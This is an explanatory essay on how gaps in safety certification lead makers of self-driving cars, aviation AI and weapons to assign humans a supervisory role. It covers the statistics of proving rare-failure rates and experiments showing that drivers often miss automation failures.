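# How Certification Gaps Shape Which Levels of Autonomy Are Deployed

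## What does it mean to certify autonomy and keep a human in the loop?

Certification is a formal finding, made by a public authority or by the maker under a legal duty, that a machine meets set safety requirements. Some machines can act on their own for a while, such as airliners on autopilot, cars that steer themselves and weapons that select targets. The rules for certifying them often depend on whether a human has the job of watching the machine and stepping in, an arrangement commonly called "a human in the loop".

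Suppose two Tesla Model Ys carry paying passengers around Austin, Texas, and both steer, brake and change lanes by themselves. In one, a driver sits at the wheel and must watch the road and take over when necessary. The other has nobody in the driver's seat. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which became law in 2025, only the company running the driverless car needs an authorisation from the state, and it commits a separate offence each day it operates without one.

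Tesla's cars come close to this pairing. The company had 42 robotaxis on the state register when the rule became enforceable in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). EVMagz concluded from the identification numbers that all of them appeared to be Model Ys, which private customers also drive. Those customers must still supervise their cars, and Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reported that Tesla does not expect to lift that requirement before the second quarter of 2027.

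The extra requirements for a driverless company are light. The company signs a statement that each car can obey traffic law, carries a recording device, complies with federal law, can bring itself to a safe stop if its driving system fails, and has registration and insurance. It also certifies that the state's Department of Public Safety has a plan for how emergency crews should handle the car. Under the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorisation costs nothing and never expires, and by law the department "shall approve" a complete application. The requirements include no driving test or accident statistics. But a company could not truthfully certify the safe stop for a car that relies on a person to notice trouble, so employing a driver spares the company a technical commitment as well as some paperwork.

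The law also defines "human driver" broadly, as a person in the car who controls all or part of the driving task. That task includes monitoring the road, so someone who only watches the road would arguably qualify.

### Who certifies

A public authority examines an aircraft's design before passengers may board. In the United States, this is the Federal Aviation Administration, and in Europe, it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In this process, called type certification, the manufacturer supplies evidence about one design, and the authority's approval covers every copy built to it. The authority can ask for more evidence or refuse approval. Applicants with new technology may not know beforehand what evidence will suffice, so EASA has published a concept paper on machine learning that gives them an early view of what it may expect. European countries apply the same principle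 to cars, including those that a driver supervises, through a procedure called type approval.

American carmakers certify for themselves that a car meets federal safety standards before putting it on the road, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards if it has doubts. For example, a day after Tesla began offering rides in its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the vehicle complied with safety rules (CultureMap Austin, *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free taxis in Austin*, 2026). By late November, 1,107 Cybercabs were registered in Texas (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

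Carmakers have had similar freedom in classifying a car's level of automation. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, federal guidance from 2016 left that decision to the manufacturer, and NHTSA would advise the company if it disagreed.

The US Defense Department certifies its own weapons, in the sense that it commissions them, tests them and decides whether to field them. Its policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off the engagement or seek the operator's input. Some weapons also need approval from three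 top officials before formal development and from three again before fielding, though the directive exempts several classes of weapon from this review. Congress receives reports and notice of waivers, but the department decides whether to approve a weapon.

### Three scales of autonomy

Each field has its own scale of autonomy. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, maintains six levels of driving automation, of which Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision. The Pentagon sorts weapons into three categories. EASA has three levels for artificial intelligence in aviation, which are unrelated to SAE's levels despite the shared numbers.

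| Scale | Category | The human's assigned part |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (SAE) | Level 2 | Supervises constantly, and must notice trouble without a warning |
| | Level 3 | May look away, but must take over on request |
| | Level 4 | None, within set conditions |
| Weapons (Pentagon) | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or group of targets |
| | Operator-supervised | Watches, and can halt an engagement |
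| | Autonomous | None needed after activation |
| Aviation AI (EASA) | Level 1, "assistance to human" | Does the task with the AI's help |
| | Level 2, "human-AI teaming" | Shares the task with the AI |
| | Level 3, "advanced automation" | Little; the AI carries the task |

The Pentagon's categories correspond to a human in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must act before the machine can. A person on the loop watches the machine and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

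All of these scales classify machines more by the person's role than by what the machine can do. The Congressional Research Service says that the definitions for weapons rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. Some guided missiles that find their own way after launch count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. EASA's labels also describe a relation between a person and a system, although an applicant in aviation must convince an authority.

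The driving levels go furthest in this direction. Under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of the standard, a "role" is the part that the design assigns to someone, whatever that person actually does. In one of its examples, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still responsible for taking over, and the system is still Level 3. Levels express what the manufacturer intends and are "assigned, rather than measured". *J3016* concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify one.

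A car could cross the United States without a single intervention and still be Level 2, provided its maker intended a person to supervise. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives this example in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. He argues that an onlooker can hardly tell a supervised Level 2 car from a Level 4 test car with a safety driver, since the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". Many US state laws cover only Levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by giving a person some part in the operation and declaring the system Level 2. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole.

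A maker can change a system's category on paper only within limits. A Level 4 design stays Level 4 when a test driver is aboard, because *J3016* bases the level on the intended production design. A system that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over when it fails is Level 3, so a company can't properly call it Level 4. A maker can move a capable system down to Level 2 by telling drivers to keep watching, but moving a system up requires promising that it can drive unsupervised. Changing a weapon's category may require new equipment, such as a link that lets an operator halt an attack.

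J3016 is a taxonomy that, by its own terms, imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about a system's performance, but legislators have given it legal force. The Texas law defines automated vehicles as those capable of operating at J3016's Level 4 or 5, so who needs the state's authorisation depends on a category that no test can verify.

### Three claims to test

If the maker sets the level of autonomy by setting the human's role, and the level determines which rules apply, then a maker that cannot prove its machine safe on its own can name a human supervisor instead. The certification gap is the difference between the evidence needed to show that a system is safe without a human and the evidence that available methods can supply. The gap can be wide because serious failures are rare, and showing that they are rare enough takes a great deal of testing. Certification credit is the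 reduction in what a maker must show about the machine, on the assumption that a human will catch its failures.

The hypothesis that certification gaps hold down the level of autonomy consists of three claims:

1. Naming a human supervisor lowers the burden of proof.
2. Organisations choose the lower level of autonomy for that reason.
3. Nobody tests the human's performance to the standard that the credit implies.

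These claims need different evidence, and one may hold where another fails. The claim about the burden of proof can be checked mostly by reading the rules. It would be false wherever an authority required the same evidence about the machine whether or not a human supervised it. Texas's rules support the claim only weakly because they require so little of a driverless operator.

The claim about motive is much harder to establish. A company might keep a driver because the driver takes the blame for crashes, because full autonomy costs too much, or because the machine is not good enough yet. Koopman thinks companies use the Level 2 label both to avoid regulation and to be able to blame the human. Tesla's record in Texas is also ambiguous. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reports that the company certified its robotaxis as Level 4 after earlier classifying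 its vehicles as Level 2. Easy certification may have made the higher level attractive, or the software may have improved enough to justify it. Better evidence would come from organisations that changed level when the rules changed, without changing the machine.

The claim about testing depends on the supervisor's miss rate, the share of dangerous machine failures that the person does not catch in time. A rule that lets a machine fail ten times as often because someone is watching relies on that person to catch at least nine failures in ten. Experiments could check whether supervisors do, and the claim is false wherever a regulator or maker has run such experiments and the supervisors have met the standard.

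### What counts as substantive oversight

A person can hold the post of supervisor without being able to supervise. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include humans only "to check a box", with a design that leaves no room for their judgement. They accept that a human in the loop can be effective, but only through deliberate design and with a substantive argument that the system as built achieves its purpose. Substantive oversight, in the strict sense, has five conditions:

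- Time: the interval between the first sign of trouble and the harm is longer than the person needs to notice, decide and act. Koopman puts the best-case response at a fraction of a second, but a driver whose mind has wandered can need tens of seconds, and a drive can turn from normal to fatal in far less.
- Information: the person can see what the machine is doing and knows where it is likely to fail. A warning that a car needs visible lane markings is of little use to a driver who cannot judge how worn is too worn.
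- Skill: the person knows how to intervene and has kept in practice, which is difficult when the machine does nearly all the work.
- Means to intervene: the person has controls that work, and the authority to use them.
- Measured performance: someone has tested how often people in that position catch realistic failures in time.

Measurement belongs on the list because attention can lapse even when all the other conditions appear to be met. Koopman imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and then drives through the thousandth. The driver can see the sign, knows how to brake and can reach the pedal, but is probably no longer checking after so many correct stops. Inspecting the car and the driver's licence would not reveal this lapse.

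Oversight is nominal when it exists in rules or documents but nobody could reasonably expect it to stop the failures it is credited with preventing. Some oversight falls in between because it may be good but is unproven, as when a supervisor has time, information, skill and working controls but no record of performance.

A human can be useful without meeting the full test. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for arrangements in which a person can stop a machine but cannot otherwise affect what it does, like a driver who can only accept or reject a suggested route. They allow that such a person may still have an important safety role as a final gatekeeper, and they warn against scapegoating someone who had little influence over the failure. Other people help afterwards, for example by correcting wrong decisions or hearing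 appeals, which Manheim and Homewood class as remedial oversight.

The certification credit such a person deserves depends on the type of failure. The Texas law requires driverless operators to tell emergency crews how to reach a fleet support specialist while a vehicle is operating. That specialist may well help firefighters move a stalled taxi out of their way, but cannot help a pedestrian who steps out a second before the car arrives.

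## Why is high autonomy hard to verify, and what changes when a human is added?

The most direct way to show that a machine is safe on its own is to run it and count its failures. This works for common failures such as scraped bumpers but works badly for deaths, which are rare even when humans drive. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving car could cover 10 million miles without killing anyone and still be several times as dangerous as the average driver.

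### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same small probability p of failing on every trial, where a trial might be one mile of driving, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who has seen n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains possible satisfies

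(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Conversely, showing that the rate is below p takes about 3/p clean trials.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. It uses the 2013 American traffic death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

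The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death during the test would raise it to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. A regulator could instead accept 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, and require only about 64 million miles without a death.

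Injuries are much easier to study than deaths. Police and insurers receive reports of about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so roughly 4 million miles without one would show that an autonomous car causes injuries no more often than human drivers do. But a good injury record does not guarantee a low death rate, because the rare failures that kill people may have different causes.

Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo had 577 robotaxis in Texas alone in 2026, enough to cover 275 million miles in a little over two years at RAND's assumed pace. But those cars are already carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many such vehicles were on the road. A regulator who has to decide before then must do so without this evidence.

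### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation has faced this problem for longer and with stricter targets, such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

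Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data from six experimental programs to test whether programmers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain after long testing rarely cause failures.

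Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argued that an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running for as long again. To have even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore first watch a billion failure-free hours. Someone who starts with strong confidence in the program can claim more, but most of the claim then rests on that initial confidence, which needs its own justification.

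Littlewood and Strigini defend these strict targets by pointing out that, even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

### Why a software update weakens earlier evidence

These calculations all assume that neither the machine nor its use changes. Strigini (2025) made this assumption explicit when defending RAND's conclusion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list. A software update violates the assumption. It may fix one fault and introduce another, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Miles driven with the old version are therefore uncertain evidence about the new version's safety.

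Miles driven before a change are still useful evidence, but it would be reckless to count them in full. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a way to give old evidence partial weight. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter begins to drive there in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because the assessor's remaining doubt is about how the seasons compare. This is an easy case because the software stays the same, and the method does not yet cover software updates.

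Makers can track when their safety evidence goes out of date. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which uses a driving system from the British company Wayve as its case study, includes an analysis of how each update affects safety. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any claim about a language model's reliability specify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. Assessors can use good records of this kind to identify which tests to repeat, but someone still has to run those tests again.

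### Why inspection cannot fill the gap

Regulators accept critical airliner software without a million years of testing, largely because of how engineers wrote and checked it. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's main software standard, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to a requirement, so a reviewer can check why any line exists and what it should do.

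This process gives grounds for confidence but doesn't measure a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed".

Inspection works much less well on components that learn from data, such as the neural networks a self-driving car uses to recognise pedestrians. One reason is that nobody can fully specify what such a network should do. A pedestrian may be carrying a mattress or crouching behind a pram, so developers supply thousands of examples instead of a definition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "specification bottleneck". Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and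 unstated expectations.

Even a clear requirement can't be traced to a particular line of code in a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no weight stands for "stop for a child". An inspector could read every weight and still be unable to predict what the car will do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

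Unfamiliar inputs make verification even harder. An engineer can load a bridge well beyond its expected traffic and infer that it will carry lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no comparable safety margin, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than above a certain load. A network that recognises pedestrians in heavy rain may miss one in light rain with a low sun behind her. Testers can add that scene to their tests once they think of it, but there are other dangerous scenes that nobody has thought of.

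Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried to take a simple learned system through this process. The system identifies which light is plugged into an aircraft's electronics by measuring voltage at different currents. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire, so the team rated that error catastrophic and called for safeguards in the surrounding design. They met key objectives of EASA's proposed process for machine learning, but said it was still unclear how to check that training data express what the designer intended, how much testing is enough, and how to prevent unintended behaviour.

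### What assurance research can show

Researchers can now prove strong results about some small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) divides the range of possible inputs into a finite grid and checks the network's answer at every point against a formal specification. If all the answers are right, the network is guaranteed to meet the specification on that grid, without relying on statistics. A network with four inputs of 100 possible values each has 100 million combinations, which a computer can check. But the number of possible black-and-white photographs 100 pixels square, with 256 shades of grey, has more than 24,000 digits, which is far too many to check. The method also needs a formal specification, which pedestrian recognition lacks.

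For large networks, an alternative is to calculate a limit on how much worse performance could be on new data than on the training data. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that these limits are usually too loose to be useful.

Developers can also build some requirements into a network. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes "shield layers" that assign zero probability to outputs that would break a given constraint. A layer like this could stop a car from steering towards an object it has detected, but not towards one it has failed to detect.

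A broader approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts such arguments to systems that learn by trial and error, which conventional safety standards have not handled well. A safety case combines tests, proofs and design reviews, and makes weak points in the argument easier to see, though its conclusion can still be wrong.

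*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example of how much the chance of a mistaken certification matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models meet their target of one accident in 10 million flights, but 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of about one in 1,000 of an accident on that flight. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10% of models that were wrongly certified. If the assessor could also support a weaker backup claim, that even the bad models have no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

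### The arithmetic of supervision

A human supervisor can provide this kind of backup. People deal reasonably well with many situations that no specification lists, so a carmaker can leave unfamiliar cases to the driver. Luettig and colleagues observe that the car industry relies both on millions of hours of driving and on human drivers who are expected to intervene.

The effect on the burden of proof follows from a simple formula. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the supervisor and the car as one combined system, whose failures include those that the car makes and the person does not correct:

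harm rate = machine failure rate × miss rate

Here, a machine failure means one that would kill somebody if nobody intervened. The formula leaves out the harm supervisors cause by intervening when they should not.

If a regulator credits the driver with catching 99% of dangerous failures, the machine can fail 100 times as often and still meet RAND's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That allows 1.09 failures per million miles, and by the rule of three, the maker needs only about 2.75 million failure-free miles to demonstrate it. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars could drive that distance in under seven weeks, instead of 12.5 years. However, testers must count failures that a safety driver corrected, which means working out afterwards what the car would have done alone.

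Suppose the driver actually catches 70%. The miss rate is then 30% instead of 1%, so a machine that just meets its relaxed limit causes about 33 deaths per 100 million miles, 30 times the target.

| Failures the regulator assumes the driver catches | Failure-free miles the machine needs | Highest harm rate if the driver really catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 275 million | 0.3 times the target |
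| 90% | 27.5 million | 3 times the target |
| 99% | 2.75 million | 30 times the target |
| 99.9% | 275,000 | 300 times the target |

The percentages are illustrative, and the last column describes the worst machine consistent with the test result. The actual machine may be far better, but 2.75 million miles of testing cannot show that. In the first row, the maker has proved the machine safe without a driver, so adding even a mediocre driver makes the car safer. The more credit the driver is given, the greater the danger if that driver is mediocre.

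A regulator might respond by requiring proof that drivers catch 99% of dangerous failures. The rule of three applies to people too, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 such failures, with the driver catching every one. If the machine fails 1.09 times per million miles, 300 failures take about 275 million miles to occur. Testing the driver on the road would therefore use up all the miles that crediting the driver was supposed to save. The credit saves effort only if researchers can measure drivers with far fewer road miles, such as by staging failures in a simulator or on a test track. This is feasible, but people who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than commuters on a familiar road.

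### Why the two rates are not independent

Under the formula, making the machine ten times as reliable makes the car ten times as safe only if the miss rate stays the same. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision gets harder as the technology matures. One example is the driver who stops checking the car after 999 correct stops. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) lists the perception that a system has become more reliable as one cause of such complacency.

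Suppose a car fails dangerously once every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of the failures, leaving one harmful event per million miles. Engineers then improve the car until it fails once every 100,000 miles, but the driver becomes less attentive and catches only 90%. The rate of harmful events is still one per million miles. If the driver caught only 80%, the improved car would be twice as dangerous as the old one. Experiments would have to determine whether real drivers decline this much, but a manufacturer cannot assume that the catch rate measured on an early version still holds for a later one.

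The miss rate can also rise while the driver stays just as attentive. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous failures, 90 develop slowly and the driver catches them all, while 10 are too sudden for anyone to catch. The miss rate is 10%. If engineers eliminate the 90 slow failures, the machine's failure rate falls by 90% and the miss rate rises to 100%, but just as many people get hurt because the driver was already catching the slow failures. For this reason, Koopman and Osyk require a safety case to show that a person can manage the kinds of failure the car has.

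A person and a machine may also struggle with the same scenes. For example, low sun can blind both a driver and a camera. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that spots 60% will together miss only 8%, since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The paper notes that such gains depend on weakly correlated errors. If the AI spotted only hazards that the person already spots, the pair would miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

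*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, concludes that a human reviewer's independence from a machine has to be measured, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy that independence. For instance, a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may adopt it.

### How far other evidence reduces the mileage

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need more than test mileage, and simulation is the most obvious additional method. Most miles are uneventful, so testers can concentrate on dangerous situations and then weight the results by how often those situations arise on real roads, a technique called importance sampling. If one mile in 1,000 contains a dangerous situation and fatal failures happen only in those miles, then 275,000 dangerous miles provide as much evidence as 275 million miles of ordinary driving.

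This greatly reduces the driving needed, and simulators can run day and night without endangering anyone. But the result depends on knowing how common the dangerous situations are. If they actually occur in one mile in 100, the car could be ten times as deadly as the test suggests. The simulator must also reproduce whatever makes the real car fail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that accelerated methods typically need validated simulation models or detailed failure data. It also cites an argument that scenario testing still needs better statistical grounds for deciding when to stop and how much risk remains. Simulation can therefore replace a great deal of driving in situations that engineers understand, but it offers much less assurance about situations they have not imagined.

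Redundancy is attractive because the failure probabilities of independent components multiply. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each answer, with each version wrong once in a million runs. The chance of a wrong majority in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different sensors, such as cameras and radar, may share fewer weaknesses than different programs do, but proving that they almost never fail together takes about as much testing as proving the whole system safe.

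A runtime monitor is a program that checks the driving software while it runs. In a common design, the learned software proposes a manoeuvre, a checker accepts or rejects it, and a fallback can bring the car to a safe stop. The checker can be much simpler than the learned software, so engineers may be able to inspect it by conventional means. In effect, it takes the driver's place in the formula and has its own miss rate. Engineers can measure that rate by running the checker through the same staged failures thousands of times, which would bore a human driver and distort the results. But a checker that relies on the car's own cameras may miss any hazard the cameras fail to capture.

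Proving that a monitor is extremely reliable can also be very hard. In an illustrative calculation by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An analysis that distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers requires roughly 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence, about 1,000 times as many as an analysis that combines the two. Under weaker assumptions about the monitor, no number of further correct decisions is enough. Monitors make many decisions a minute, so large fleets accumulate decisions faster than miles. But decisions made a fraction of a second apart concern nearly the same scene, so counting each as a separate trial exaggerates the evidence.

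Makers can also introduce a machine gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet operates first and the permitted amount of driving increases as the fleet builds a safe record. This limits the number of people at risk while there is little evidence of safety. The first cars still need another justification for being on the road, and a supervisor with a known miss rate could provide part of it.

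## How well do people supervise automation in experiments?

How much certification credit human supervisors deserve depends on how often they miss failures. Researchers estimate this rate by staging failures in laboratories, in driving simulators and on test tracks, then counting how many people catch them. Much of this work builds on a short 1983 paper about industrial plants.

### The work that automation leaves behind

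Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. In a processing plant or a cockpit, the operator ends up monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and both jobs get harder as the system improves.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. A once-experienced operator who has only been watching may now perform like the novice. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations of operators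 would lack.

An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. In manual plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. If a plant installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people do, nobody can check those decisions as they are made.

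These arguments are supported by examples and do not provide a miss rate. They imply that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch the failures of automation they have got used to. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level in one condition and switched between the two levels every ten minutes in the other.

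After about 20 minutes, people detected substantially fewer of an automated routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The routine with constant reliability still failed sometimes, so a regulator cannot assume that a machine's occasional mistakes will keep its supervisor alert.

Later researchers asked whether people cope worse with a breakdown when the machine has been doing more of the work. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation was higher if the machine did more of the work at one stage of a task or took on a later stage. The stages were, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

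The team measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In the six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose the action, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure.

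These figures show how consistently performance fell, but not how far. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the 18 used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested their claim, though they conceded that their own evidence included few real operators in complex settings. The effect is fairly well supported for novices on simplified tasks but still disputed for trained professionals.

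### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself behind another car for 30 minutes, mostly at 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it. An attentive driver could also have glimpsed the object on a bend, about 14 seconds before reaching it.

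The 30 drivers in the first experiment received only a brief instruction to supervise, and their car braked by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at some point, one for almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had more help. They read or heard detailed instructions about their duty to intervene, and the car displayed a reminder when they looked away for too long. Sixty of them also had half an hour of training, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. This time the car did not brake. These drivers watched the road much more closely, but 21 of the 76, or 28%, hit the object. Among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, as did seven of the 30 who were allowed to take them off.

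Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed video of these 76 drivers and found that those with their hands on the wheel began steering no earlier than the rest. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that all but one of the drivers showed visible surprise, so most of those who crashed had probably noticed the object. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so those who crashed may have overstated their trust to explain the crash.

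If a regulator had assumed that such drivers would catch 99% of failures like this one, the worst car that met its relaxed limit could cause 28 times the intended harm. But the 28% miss rate applies only to this situation, and with only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The drivers knew they were in an experiment with a safety driver aboard, and two who crashed said they had decided not to intervene. Nobody met the same obstacle while driving manually, so some might have hit it anyway. Owners might miss more failures than these drivers did, because they may supervise their cars for years instead of half an hour, and few of them attend a class first.

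### Takeover requests

A Level 3 car lets its driver look away and signals when the driver must take over. Pipkorn tested this with 17 drivers, who played a game on a tablet while the car drove. The car signalled them to take over five to six seconds before the car in front changed lane and revealed roadworks marked with cones. All 17 took over and steered through without touching a cone, about as well as when they had driven manually throughout. The length of the automated stretch beforehand made little difference, but all the stretches tested were shorter than 15 minutes.

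The drivers with the tablet had been paying far less attention than the drivers who hit the garbage bag, yet they did better, probably because their task was easier. A driver who gets a takeover request knows the car needs help and only has to look up, take the wheel and drive. A supervisor who gets no request must notice the hazard, realise that the car is not going to react, and overrule it, all within a few seconds. Many of the drivers who crashed noticed the hazard but did not overrule the car in time.

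Pipkorn warns that the two events differed in other ways. The roadworks were less urgent, and the drivers had met them before, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the request. Seventeen successes are also weak evidence by certification standards, because the reasoning behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 16% for the share of drivers who would fail.

Pipkorn cites takeover times from other studies that range from 0.7 to 23.8 seconds. Drivers generally take longer when they have longer to respond. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Drivers can respond quickly without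 being fully aware of the traffic. In one on-road study the paper cites, drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they were watching the road as much as in normal driving.

Several simulator studies found that people drive worse just after taking over from automation. Pipkorn points out that in those experiments the request to take over came only once the hazard was visible. Drivers lost time returning their hands to the wheel and then had to swerve harder, which could explain the poor driving even if they were thinking clearly.

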